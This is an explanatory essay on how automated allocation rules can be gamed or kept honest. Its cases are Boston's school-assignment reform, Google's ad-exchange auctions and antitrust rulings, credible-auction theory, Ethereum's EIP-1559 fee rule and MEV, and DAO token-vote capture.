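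Some attempts to score well benefit the public. A firm that hires qualified engineers because the criteria reward them will probably build a better bridge. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) examines when a scoring rule encourages real improvement and when it encourages gaming, and shows that if any reasonable rule can direct effort to the right place, a simple weighted sum can too. Procurement scores usually take this form, so the form itself is not an obstacle, but the designer has to choose features that take less effort to improve than to fake.

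Keeping the criteria secret would make it harder for bidders to game them. But losing bidders couldn't check the result, and agency insiders could sell the criteria's weights, which is the kind of corruption that automation was supposed to end.

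## School assignment in Boston

Families choosing a public school in Boston also faced a published rule, and many learned to game it. Until 2005, the school department's program could send a child to a worse school because her parents had honestly listed their favourite first. The city then switched to a strategy-proof rule. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, who had advised the city on the change, describe it in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006). They knew of no earlier case in which strategy-proofness had become an aim of public policy.

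### The old rule

Each family ranked up to five schools. Each school had a priority order over its applicants, which the school department set and the school could not alter. Children who already attended the school, or one that fed into it, came first. Then came children with a brother or sister there and, for half of the seats, children who lived within walking distance. A lottery number broke ties. The program then worked in rounds:

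1. It looked only at first choices. Each school gave its seats, in priority order, to the children who had ranked it first, and these places were final.
2. It took the children who still had no place and looked at their second choices. Each school with seats left gave them, again in priority order, to the children who had ranked it second.
3. It went on in the same way through the third, fourth and fifth choices.

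Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank the schools A, B, C, while student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and school B's is 2, 3, 1.

If all three students tell the truth, students 1 and 2 both ask for A in the first round, and student 1 gets it. Student 3 gets B because no one else asks for it in that round. In the second round, student 2 asks for B, where she has the highest priority, but its only seat is taken, so she ends up at C. If she had ranked B first, her priority would have gotten her the seat ahead of student 3.

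### Deferred acceptance

The rule that replaced this one, deferred acceptance, comes from a 1962 paper by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. American hospitals had adopted a similar rule for hiring junior doctors a decade earlier. The main difference from the old rule is that no place is final until the procedure ends.

1. Every student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
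2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on her list. Each school compares its new applicants with those it is already holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority, and rejects the rest, who may include students it was holding a moment ago.
3. The second step repeats until no rejected student has a school left to try. The provisional places then become final.

When the students submit truthful lists, school A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while school B holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which holds her and rejects student 3 because she ranks higher there. Student 3 applies to A, which rejects him because student 1 ranks higher, and he ends up at C.

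| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, everyone truthful | A | C | B |
| Old rule, student 2 ranks B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone truthful | A | B | C |

Under this rule, a rejection does not hurt a student's chances at other schools. When A rejected student 2, she had the same priority at B as if she had applied there first, and she could still get B's seat. This removes the old reason for lying, but strategy-proofness also means that no other lie can get a student into a school she prefers.

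Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof because the schools a student can get into depend only on the priority orders and other students' lists. We can find the schools open to student 2 by leaving her out and letting the schools make offers to the other two students in priority order. A makes an offer to student 1 and B to student 3. Both accept, since these are their favourites, and both turn down C. Student 2 can get into any school that still has a free seat or has given one to a student with lower priority than hers, which here means B and C. Deferred acceptance gives her whichever open school she ranked highest, so she can't do better than ranking the schools truthfully. The second-price auction is strategy-proof for a similar reason.

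Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each student is assumed to care only about her own seat. The guarantee also requires letting families list as many schools as they like, as the economists proposed for Boston. If the limit were still five, a child likely to be rejected by five popular schools would have a reason to replace one of them with a safer choice.

### Who gained from the old rule

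The West Zone Parents Group, about 180 well-informed parents, met regularly before each admissions season to discuss choosing an elementary school. The minutes of an October 2003 meeting recommend either ranking first a school you liked that had places to spare, or ranking a popular school first and a less popular one second as a "safe" choice. Members also shared information by e-mail. One parent feared that the Philbrick school had become so popular that it was worth listing only as a first choice, and another replied with an estimate of how many younger siblings would take places there that year. The school department's own guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice" to consider less popular schools.

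Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analyzed the advantage this kind of knowledge gave families. In their model, sincere families always submit their true ranking, and sophisticated families submit the list that serves them best given what the others do. Pathak and Sönmez proved that the old rule then produces the same assignments as if sophisticated students had priority over sincere ones at every school the sincere ones did not rank first.

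A small change to the example shows how this happens. Suppose student 3 prefers A to B, like the other two, but knows that he is last in line for A. He ranks B first and gets it, while student 2, who is sincere and has a better claim to B, goes to C. Under deferred acceptance, student 3 would have gone to C however he ranked the schools. If student 2 also learns to rank strategically, she puts B first and takes the seat, and student 3 goes to C. Pathak and Sönmez showed that, in general, when a sincere student becomes sophisticated, the students who were already sophisticated never gain and sometimes lose, assuming that the sophisticated students all coordinate on the equilibrium that suits them best.

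On the same assumption, sophisticated students do at least as well under the old rule as under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone group told a public hearing in June 2005 not to change the algorithm, and asked for more resources so that parents could make an informed choice. If this was capture, it was mild. There is no sign that anyone designed the rule for these parents, but they had learned to use it and could do worse under its replacement.

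The old rule may tend to hurt families who rank schools sincerely, but it does not always do so. In the original example, student 3 is truthful and gets B under the old rule but C under deferred acceptance. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studies large school systems with coarse priorities, in which many applicants to a school have equal standing. It finds that many sincere students may prefer the old rule and many sophisticated students may prefer deferred acceptance.

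A city also cannot count on experience to solve the problem. In *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism*, Çelebi (2024) modelled families who look at last year's admission cutoffs before filling in their lists. If all families list their true preferences in the first year and adjust to the cutoffs after that, the Boston mechanism eventually gives the same result as deferred acceptance. If some families never adjust, they keep losing their priority to those who do.

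### The evidence and the vote

The economists got involved after a 2003 *Boston Globe* story about the rule's weaknesses. School officials at first doubted that parents were misreporting their preferences. The economists asked them which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority.

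The department's records showed the same pattern. In 2001–02 the Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 children ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. First choices filled the school, so those 45 families wasted their second choice. Most parents seem to have understood this risk at their local schools. The Timilty, a middle school that admitted children from the whole city, had 263 places, and 618 children ranked it first and 536 ranked it second, although the second group had no chance of a place. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues point out that parents interested in citywide schools had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

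Of the 15,135 students in the study, 2,910 listed two oversubscribed schools as their first and second choices. About 27 per cent of these students got none of the schools on their list, compared with under 2 per cent of the other students. Most of this difference probably comes from aiming at popular schools, which can be a sensible gamble. When the economists reran the assignment without the wasted second choice, only 63 of the 782 unplaced students would have got a school they had listed. They treat this as a lower bound on the harm. But their reconstruction of the program failed to match more than a thousand of the actual assignments, so I would not put much weight on a figure as small as 63.

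The evidence that families responded to the incentive is much stronger than the estimate of how many it hurt.

The usual measure of success, the share of children who got their first choice, made the old rule look better than it was, because it included families that had given up on their favourite and listed a school they could get into. Under the old rule the share was between 77 and 86 per cent, depending on the grade. When the economists ran the 2001–02 lists for elementary schools through deferred acceptance, it fell from 77.9 to 73.7 per cent, so the city had to accept a new rule that would look slightly worse on this measure.

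At the hearing in June 2005, a father who had been through the process 12 times with four children said that other parents called him every year and he had to tell them, "don't make your first choice your first choice." Thomas Payzant, the superintendent of schools, had already recommended the change. He wrote that the most compelling argument for it was that families could list their true choices without endangering their chances at any school. He added that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. His staff expected the change to let them give parents clear advice and learn from the lists which schools families wanted. The School Committee, the city's school board, voted for the change in July.

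The economists had offered the city two strategy-proof rules, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Under top trading cycles, a child with priority at one school can trade it with a child who has priority at another if each prefers the other's school. A third child may then lose a place to somebody with lower priority. Deferred acceptance never allows that, but it can leave two children at schools they would both prefer to swap. A community task force had at first recommended top trading cycles. Payzant chose deferred acceptance, partly because he thought that some priorities, such as those for siblings, should not be tradable.

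### Misreporting when the truth is safe

Payzant's argument works best if families tell the truth once it is safe to do so, and some people don't. Israel uses deferred acceptance to assign applicants to master's programmes in psychology, some of which offer places both with and without funding. The funding is prestigious and has no conditions, so there is no apparent reason to prefer the unfunded place in the same programme. Yet Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment* that a large fraction of applicants ranked the unfunded place higher. The applicants were highly educated, and the organisers had told them in numerous ways that the rule was strategy-proof. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport, perhaps because they hoped that asking for less would improve their chances.

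Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) offers a reason why such reassurance may fail. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, from the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has a truthful strategy that is obviously dominant.

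Deferred acceptance is generally not obviously strategy-proof. In the original example, student 3 may end up at C if he truthfully ranks B first, whereas he might get A by ranking A first. Whenever he would get A by lying, he would get either A or B by ranking truthfully. But he can see this only by going through the other students' possible lists one by one, and Li's theory concerns people who can't reason this way.

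Li tested the idea on students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four for four cash prizes. Each player had a priority score and could see what every prize was worth. In one version, all four submitted ranked lists, and the computer gave each player, in order of priority, the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. In the other version, players took turns to pick a prize. Both versions should give the same result, and the best list ranks the prizes by value. But 36 per cent of the games with lists ended differently from how they would have with truthful play, compared with 7 per cent of the games with turns. The rates were similar, at 40 and 8 per cent, in a single game with stakes twelve times as high.

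This result comes from a laboratory experiment with small sums of money, but the game with lists closely resembles school assignment when every school has the same priority order. Such a district could let families choose in turn. But Boston's priorities differ by school, and Li cites a proof by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski that, for some sets of priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce deferred acceptance.

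The reform still helped families who don't strategise. Under the old rule, they could lose a place by ranking schools honestly. The new rule removed that risk, so officials can advise everyone to rank honestly. Families who don't understand or believe that advice can still lose out. If they resemble the weaker applicants in Israel, they may include many of the people Payzant wanted to protect.

### The walk-zone preference

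Boston's preference for children living within walking distance was a political compromise. In 1999 some residents wanted a return to neighbourhood schools and others wanted free choice across the city, so the School Committee gave local children priority for half of each school's seats and left the rest open to all. Over the following years, local children consistently took only about half the places at popular schools, even though they should have filled the reserved half and won some of the open seats as well.

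Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, traced the puzzle to the order in which the program filled the seats. Suppose 100 local children and 100 children from elsewhere apply to a school with 100 seats. Lottery numbers decide between children with equal priority, and each group holds 50 of the best 100 numbers. With no preference for local children, 50 of them would get in.

Boston's program filled the reserved seats first. They went to the 50 local children with the best lottery numbers, most or all of whom would have been admitted anyway. The other 50 local children had poor numbers and competed for the open seats against all the outsiders, including those with good numbers. Outsiders won all 50 open seats, so the school again admitted 50 local children. If the program had filled the open seats first, local children would have won 25 of them and then taken all 50 reserved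 seats, for a total of 75.

Dur and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning four years of real applications under different rules. The results below are for the 8,333 applicants between 2009 and 2012 to the kindergarten year that children enter at age four.

| Rule | Share of applicants assigned to a school in their walk zone |
|---|---|
| No preference for local children | 46.2% |
| Boston's actual rule | 47.2% |
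| Half the seats reserved, open seats filled first | 54.8% |
| Preference at every seat | 57.4% |

A preference that officially covered half the seats raised the local share by one percentage point. Across the grades studied, it had about the same effect as a reserve of 5 to 10 per cent would have had if the open seats had been filled first. Poor lottery numbers only partly explained the small effect. A separate lottery for the open seats would have raised the share to just 48.4 per cent, because so many local children were no longer competing when those seats were filled.

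Nobody appears to have intended this. The finding also surprised Dur and colleagues, two of whom, Pathak and Sönmez, had advised the city on the 2005 reform. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof whichever seats come first, so checking families' incentives would not have revealed the problem. But strategy-proofness did help to expose it, because families had good reason to list their true preferences and the economists could reuse those lists to work out what assignments other rules would have produced.

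The finding came out during a citywide debate about school assignment in 2012 and 2013, which Mayor Thomas Menino had prompted by calling for children to attend schools closer to home. Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that their half of the compromise had been nearly worthless. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order of filling seats or abolish the preference. In March 2013 the superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing it. She argued that it had not worked as intended, and that a new system, which let families apply only to schools fairly near their homes, already favoured proximity. The city adopted the change for elementary and middle schools, so it never tried keeping the preference and filling the open seats first.

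Members of the public are unlikely to notice a problem like this on their own. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020), in *Reversing Reserves*, gave 1,013 participants in an American survey panel choices between reserve policies and found widespread misunderstanding. People who overlook the processing order can't distinguish a guaranteed minimum, which a group might have reached anyway, from places added to what the group would have won without a reserve. Some therefore support policies that do little for them. An official who understood the order could publicly reserve half the seats for a group, then use the order set in the software to remove nearly all of the benefit. The bias would be no more visible than when a ministry picks a convenient scoring weight.

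## Auctions whose operator has a stake

In some automated markets, the operator earns a share of each sale and sees the bids before anyone else does, whereas Boston's school department had no financial stake in which child got which seat. One such market is Google's advertising exchange, where a court found that the company had broken the law to protect its monopoly. Another is Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers assumed in 2021 that its operators would cheat if it was profitable, and wrote a fee rule to stop them.

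### Inventing a bid, or losing one

When somebody opens a web page, an auction usually sells the advertising space before the page finishes loading. The website's ad server offers the space, an exchange collects bids, and buying tools bid on behalf of advertisers. Google has a major product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX, and the buying tool Google Ads. Websites, known as publishers, pay AdX a 20 per cent fee. Until 2019 AdX ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

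Suppose the two bids in a second-price auction are $10 and $6, and the exchange takes a 20% fee. The honest price is $6, and the exchange earns $1.20. If the exchange invents a bid of $9.90, the price rises to $9.90 and its fee to $1.98. The winner still pays less than he bid, as the rules require, and cannot tell that the runner-up doesn't exist. The publisher also earns more, so it has no reason to complain.

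An operator that also acts for buyers can gain by dropping a bid. Suppose the bids are 10, 8 and 5, and the top two come from clients of the operator's own buying tool. Leaving fees aside, the operator charges the winner 8, tells the publisher that the second bid was 5, and keeps the difference of 3. It can spend this money on auctions that its clients would otherwise lose. Suppose that in each of three other auctions, a client bids 6 and a customer of a rival tool bids 7. The rival's customer should win and pay 6. If the operator instead raises its client's bid above 7, the client wins at a price of 7. The client pays 6, and the operator pays the remaining 1 from the money it kept.

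| | Honest auctions | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| First publisher receives | 8 | 5 |
| Other three publishers receive in total | 18 | 21 |
| All four publishers receive in total | 26 | 26 |
| Auctions won by the operator's clients | 1 | 4 |

The first publisher loses 3 dollars, but the publishers as a group lose nothing, so the scheme would not show up in their total revenue. The rival tool loses three auctions that its customers had bid enough to win, and those customers may conclude that Google's tool is better.

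### Project Bernanke

Texas and other American states allege that Google did something like this in a programme called Project Bernanke, which began in 2013. The name became public in April 2021 because Google had filed an improperly redacted document in the Texas case. Horwitz and Hagey reported the document's contents in *Google's Secret 'Project Bernanke' Revealed in Texas Antitrust Case* (*Wall Street Journal*).

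Google acknowledged in that document that the programme existed, that it used data on past bids to help Google Ads' customers win, and that Google did not tell publishers how it worked. The states cited an internal paper that put the programme's 2013 revenue at $230 million.

The states also allege in their complaint that when the two highest bids both came from Google Ads, the exchange dropped the second and paid the publisher on the basis of the third. They say Google still charged the advertiser the higher price and used the difference to inflate its customers' bids in other auctions. The states compare this to insider trading. Google replied that the complaint misrepresents its business, and that other buying tools also use data from their own past bids.

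Google was both a buying agent and the exchange that ran the auction, and different rules apply to each role. A buying agent is allowed to bid low for its clients in one auction and high in the next, and to learn from experience when to do so. An exchange that has promised a second-price auction cannot ignore the second price. Because Google held both roles, it can describe its conduct as clever bidding, while the states describe it as a rigged auction.

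### The Virginia rulings

The federal case in Virginia mostly concerned other conduct. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges (National Law Review, *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*). The core violation was tying DFP and AdX together. She rejected a third claim, which concerned the networks advertisers buy through. Bernanke operated on that side of the business.

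That October, a New York judge ruled that her findings bind Google in the private lawsuits. Search Engine Roundtable lists four practices that Google can no longer defend as lawful in those cases, and Bernanke is not among them. The publishers still have to prove that these practices harmed them, and by how much.

First Look gave AdX the chance to buy a space before other exchanges could bid for it in real time. Last Look let AdX see the best price from rival exchanges before completing its own auction. If the best outside offer was $5, an AdX buyer willing to pay $8 could win for $5.01. Dynamic Revenue Share let Google cut its fee on a sale when doing so would win the auction. Publishers had few defences, and Unified Pricing Rules removed one of them by stopping publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its competitors.

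None of these policies requires a forged bid. Last Look is like letting one contractor read all the other sealed bids before he writes his own, and the operator can grant this privilege in a published rule. Publishers knew about some of these policies and disliked them, but they depended on advertisers they could reach only through AdX.

The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, because it did not trust Google to run the exchange fairly. Judge Brinkema refused in September 2026. She wrote that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify a forced sale and that the evidence suggested a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. The European Commission, by contrast, holds that only the sale of part of Google's services would cure the problem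 created by the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026) in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

Brinkema banned the tie. She also banned First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules, except in sales that a publisher has arranged directly with a buyer. An expert for the government estimated that ending the pricing rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent. Google must give rival ad servers AdX's bids on the same terms as DFP. For each advertisement it serves, it must also supply a file showing the candidate prices, any adjustments to them, and why the winner won. A monitor may inspect Google's documents and source code and question its employees.

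The order leaves Google's stake in the auction in place and tries to make its deviations from the rules detectable. If the file is accurate, a publisher who receives it could see that an 8-dollar bid had become a 5-dollar one. But Google writes the file, and a publisher cannot tell a real losing bid from an invented one. Detection therefore depends heavily on the monitor, who will have less power than the government wanted. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies.

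The order is not yet final. The Justice Department and Google told the court in early October that they still disagreed about how quickly Google must comply and who should monitor it (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). They were still working through the final judgment in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. The changes would last six years, not the 15 the government had requested. Google intends to appeal the 2025 liability ruling, and said in October that it would ask the New York court to postpone a trial set for April. Publishers object to any postponement (Koenig, 2026, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

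Amazon has faced similar accusations to Google. In the week of Brinkema's decision, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it secretly inflated prices in its search advertising auctions. Amazon strongly disputes this, according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*.

### Why a sealed auction cannot have everything

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma*, asked which auctions would survive an operator like the one who invents a bid of 9.90. In their model the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, and an auction is credible if she cannot gain by a deviation that no single bidder could detect. They proved that no auction can have all of these properties:

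- It is optimal, meaning that it brings the seller the highest possible expected revenue.
- It is static, meaning that each bidder sends one sealed bid.
- It is strategy-proof.
- It is credible.

The result is called a trilemma because optimality is taken as given, which leaves three properties to choose from. The theorem assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution.

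Strategy-proofness and credibility conflict because of how the price is set. In a strategy-proof sealed auction, the winner's own bid cannot set his price, or he would bid less than his true value. The price must therefore come from the other bids, which he cannot see. The auctioneer can always charge him almost his full bid by claiming to have received rival bids that justify that price. She can be kept honest only if the winner knows from his own bid exactly what he should pay. The auction must then be a first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid less than their true values.

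An ascending auction removes the auctioneer's incentive to invent rival bids because it replaces the single sealed bid with a rising price and ends before she learns how much more the winner would have paid. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, which makes the optimal minimum price 50. The price has risen to 60 and one bidder remains. If the auctioneer stops, she gets 60. She could pretend that a rival is still bidding and push the price to 70, but she knows only that the last bidder's value lies between 60 and 100. He will stay until 70 with a probability of three quarters, so the bluff brings in 52.50 on average. If he had bid 95 in a sealed auction, she could have charged him 94 without risking the sale.

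Google moved AdX to first-price auctions in 2019, after much of the industry had done so. Because winners now paid what they bid, an operator could no longer raise the price by inventing a second bid, but advertisers had to guess how far below their true value to bid. An exchange can still favour one buyer by giving it a last look, which lets it see the other bids before making its own, because a first-price auction is fair only if the bids are sealed.

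*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that, despite the theorem, even the first-price auction stops being credible when the seller privately knows her own cost. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 100 as before, and the seller, whose item costs her nothing, ought to announce a minimum price of 50. She approaches the bidders one at a time, and the first offers 55. She then tells the second that the minimum is 70, as it would be if the item had cost her 40. If his value is over 70, he will bid at least 70, when he might otherwise have offered 56. If it is lower, he would have bid less than 55 and lost anyway. The lie cannot leave the seller worse off, and the second bidder cannot detect it. The ascending auction remains credible here too.

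### Commitment by cryptography

An ascending auction needs many rounds of messages, which can delay a web page that is waiting for the result. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) use commitments to reduce the number of rounds to two. To commit to a bid, the bidder combines it with a long random number, runs both through a function that nobody can practically reverse, and publishes the result. Nobody can read the bid from the result, and the bidder cannot later reveal a different bid that matches it.

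In the first round, every bidder sends a commitment and a deposit, and the seller sends all the commitments to everyone. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments, and the winner is chosen under the rules of a second-price auction with a minimum price. Any bidder who doesn't open a commitment loses the deposit, which the seller may not keep.

The seller can still invent bidders, but she has to choose their bids before she sees the real ones. Suppose the real bids are 75 and 40, and she has planted fakes at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. She opens the first three, which raises the price from 40 (or from 50, if that was the minimum) to 70. She has to leave the last two closed, because opening either would make a fake bidder win, so she loses their deposits. If the deposit is large enough, the scheme costs more than it brings in. Planting a single fake at 70 would be cheaper, but it would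 be like raising the minimum price without knowing the bids, and the minimum was already at its most profitable level.

The result depends on how common very high values are. It holds exactly for distributions with tails no fatter than the exponential's, and approximately for some with fatter tails. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that it can't hold for every distribution for which the ascending auction works, because the chance of an enormous bid can make a series of increasingly high fake bids worth the deposits they require. Bidders must also be sure they all see the same list of commitments. A blockchain can supply such a list, and according to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Chitra and colleagues showed that any public broadcast channel is enough.

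Commitments would have given only limited protection against Bernanke. They would expose an exchange that dropped an outside bidder's bid, because that bidder's commitment would be missing from the list. But a buying tool that sets its own clients' bids can commit to a low second bid from the start, and the auction will process that bid according to its rules.

### A fee that nobody collects

Ethereum is a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. About every 12 seconds one of them, the block producer, adds a block containing a limited number of transactions. The producer chooses which transactions to include and in what order. Until 2021 users competed for space by offering fees in what was effectively a first-price auction. They often overpaid because they had to guess what others were offering. In a second-price auction they wouldn't have had to guess, but a producer could have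 filled its block with fake transactions to raise the price.

The rule of August 2021 bears the number of the proposal that introduced it, EIP-1559. It sets a base fee that every transaction must pay for each unit of the computation it uses. The software computes the fee from the previous block:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (space used − target) / target)

The target is half the maximum block size. A base fee of 100 stays at 100 after a half-full block, rises to 112.5 after a full one, and falls to 87.5 after an empty one. Twenty full blocks in a row, which take about four minutes, raise it more than tenfold. Each user states the most she will pay in total and may add a tip, which goes to the producer. The software destroys the base fee, which Ethereum's users call burning.

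The software burns the base fee because a producer who received it could privately refund part of it to senders. Suppose the fee is 10 and a transaction is worth only 6 to its sender. If the producer kept the fee, the sender could pay 10 through the ledger and privately get 5 back. She would gain 1 and the producer 5. Everyone could make such deals, and the base fee would no longer determine what senders pay. When the software burns the fee, the two of them together would lose 10 to gain 6. Burning also makes fake transactions expensive, because a producer who fills a block with them has to pay the base fee on each one.

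The burn took income away from the producers, then called miners, and several large mining pools campaigned against it, but the developers adopted it anyway. The developers also had a stake, since burning coins makes the remaining ones scarcer, which benefits everyone who holds them.

### Roughgarden's three tests

The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden analysed the proposal before its adoption in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) and set three tests for any such rule. Each user should do best by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid. The producer should do best by following the rule, without adding fake transactions. No private deal between a producer and the users should make them all better off than they could be by using the rule as intended.

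Roughgarden also considered a variant with a fixed tip that users cannot raise.

| Test | First-price auction | EIP-1559 | EIP-1559 with a fixed tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | fails | holds unless the base fee is too low | holds |
| Honest producers | holds | holds | holds |
| No profitable side deals | holds | holds | holds unless the base fee is too low |

The base fee is too low if the largest permitted block can't hold every transaction whose sender would pay the fee plus the producer's small cost of including it. If the block can hold them all, a user can do no better than to state her true value as her limit and add a tip that just covers that cost. Her transaction is then included whenever it is worth its price to her. When demand exceeds the space, as in a sudden rush to buy something, users compete through their tips and again have to guess what to bid. If the tip is fixed,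 they can't compete openly, so a user who wants to jump the queue has a reason to pay the producer privately.

The second test covers only one block. A producer who leaves a block nearly empty gives up its tips but lowers the next base fee, and users may then offer larger tips. According to the proposal itself, a miner with more than half of the network's computing power might profit from this. Azouvi, Goren and colleagues showed in *Base Fee Manipulation in Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) that a miner with less than half could sometimes profit too, and that smaller miners might find it rational to join in.

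The rule seems to have done much of what Roughgarden predicted. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that after the change, users in the same block paid more similar prices and waited less. The change had little effect on the level of fees, which depends mainly on how many people want space in a block.

### What no fee rule can do

Chung and Shi proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) that no rule can pass every test during a rush if the third test also covers a deal between the producer and a single user at the others' expense. When blocks have a limited size, the only rule under which users bid honestly and no such deal is profitable is one that never accepts a transaction. The result also holds for rules that use randomness.

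The first step of the proof shows that the producer can earn nothing from the users' bids. If a user does best by bidding honestly, a slight exaggeration barely lowers her payoff, because the payoff is nearly flat around its peak. If the exaggeration raised the producer's income by more than she lost, the two could collude and share the gain. The producer's income therefore cannot depend on any user's bid, so it must be zero, as it would be if every user bid zero.

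The second step uses the limit on space. Suppose a block has room for one transaction, and two users both value it above the price. The rule sometimes has to leave one of them out. The producer earns nothing either way, so it loses nothing by ignoring the other user's bid and including the excluded user in return for a small private payment. With unlimited space nobody would be left out, and a fixed price that the software burns would satisfy every condition. EIP-1559 comes close to this case most of the time, because its blocks can grow to twice their target size.

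### Profit from the order of transactions

In the models of Roughgarden and of Chung and Shi, the producer cares only about fees. On Ethereum, a producer can often earn more by choosing the order of transactions, because many are trades and the producer can see them before they take effect.

Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000,000 dollars and 1,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant after every trade. Ignoring fees, a user who spends 100,000 dollars should receive 90.9 tokens. A producer who sees her order before it executes can first spend 50,000 dollars on 47.6 tokens. Her order then executes at a worse price, bringing her only 82.8 tokens, and pushes the price up further. The producer then sells its tokens for about 59,700 dollars, for a profit of about 9,700. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The user can limit the damage by setting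 a minimum number of tokens she will accept, but a producer can choose the size of its purchase so that she receives just over that minimum.

EIP-1559 has no effect on this. The producer has included valid transactions, collected the right tips and burned the base fee. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World* (2023), proved that once producers have such private interests in a block's contents, no fee rule of any use can keep both them and the users honest. (MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions.)

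Finding these profits takes skill and fast computers, so most producers now leave the work to specialists. Companies called builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have them published, and the producer takes the highest bid. This spreads some of the profit among thousands of ordinary producers, but it gives a few companies control over what goes into the blocks. Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, found that about 90 per cent of Ethereum's blocks came from these auctions, and that three builders made 80 per cent of those between October 2023 and March 2024. Yang, Nayak and Zhang, in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2025), reported that two builders made more than 85 per cent of all blocks.

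Some of the leading builders have ties to trading firms, and some have exclusive deals with services that send them users' orders. These builders see orders that their competitors don't, an advantage similar to the one Google had from Last Look. According to Öz and colleagues, the builders with the most exclusive orders earn the most, but a newcomer struggles to attract such orders until it wins a large share of blocks. One proposed remedy is for users to encrypt their transactions until the sequence is fixed, which would apply Ferreira and Weinberg's locked boxes to trades instead of bids.

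## Organisations governed by token votes

Ethereum also runs programs, some of which hold money for a group of people. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its treasury and spending rules in code on a blockchain, and the code carries out the proposals that members approve. Most large DAOs control financial services such as lending platforms and exchanges, and others fund research or collect art. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put DAOs' combined treasuries at over 30 billion dollars.

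### How a token vote works

Votes come from governance tokens, which anyone can trade and which usually carry one vote each. (Counting one vote per account would invite Sybil attacks.) Holders can vote themselves or lend their votes to a representative, called a delegate. Where the whole process runs on the blockchain, it usually goes like this:

1. Somebody who controls enough votes submits a proposal, together with the code that will run if it passes.
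2. After a delay, the program records how many votes each account has. Tokens bought later don't count.
3. Voting stays open for a fixed period, often several days.
4. The proposal passes if most votes favour it and enough people have voted to meet a minimum, the quorum.
5. After a second delay, anyone can trigger the code, which might send a million dollars to a named account.

The case for DAOs rests on the automatic execution of votes. In an ordinary association, members can vote for a payment, but a treasurer has to make it and could refuse or take the money. When a DAO's code makes the payment, no official can block a valid vote or divert the funds. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, argue that closed decision-making in centralised organisations leads to corruption, and that DAOs promise a remedy by making the rules and votes visible to every member.

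Many DAOs give up part of this advantage to save money. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 of the largest DAOs and found that 24 hold their votes off the blockchain, where voting is free. The result then takes effect only if trusted people carry it out, and they can decline.

### The price of capture

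Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens, which trade at 2 dollars each, and its treasury holds 20 million dollars in other currencies. An attacker proposes to send the whole treasury to himself. Holders of 800,000 tokens vote against him and the rest don't vote. If the vote meets the quorum, he needs 800,001 tokens to win, which cost about 1.6 million dollars. Even if the theft makes the tokens worthless, he gains about 18.4 million dollars.

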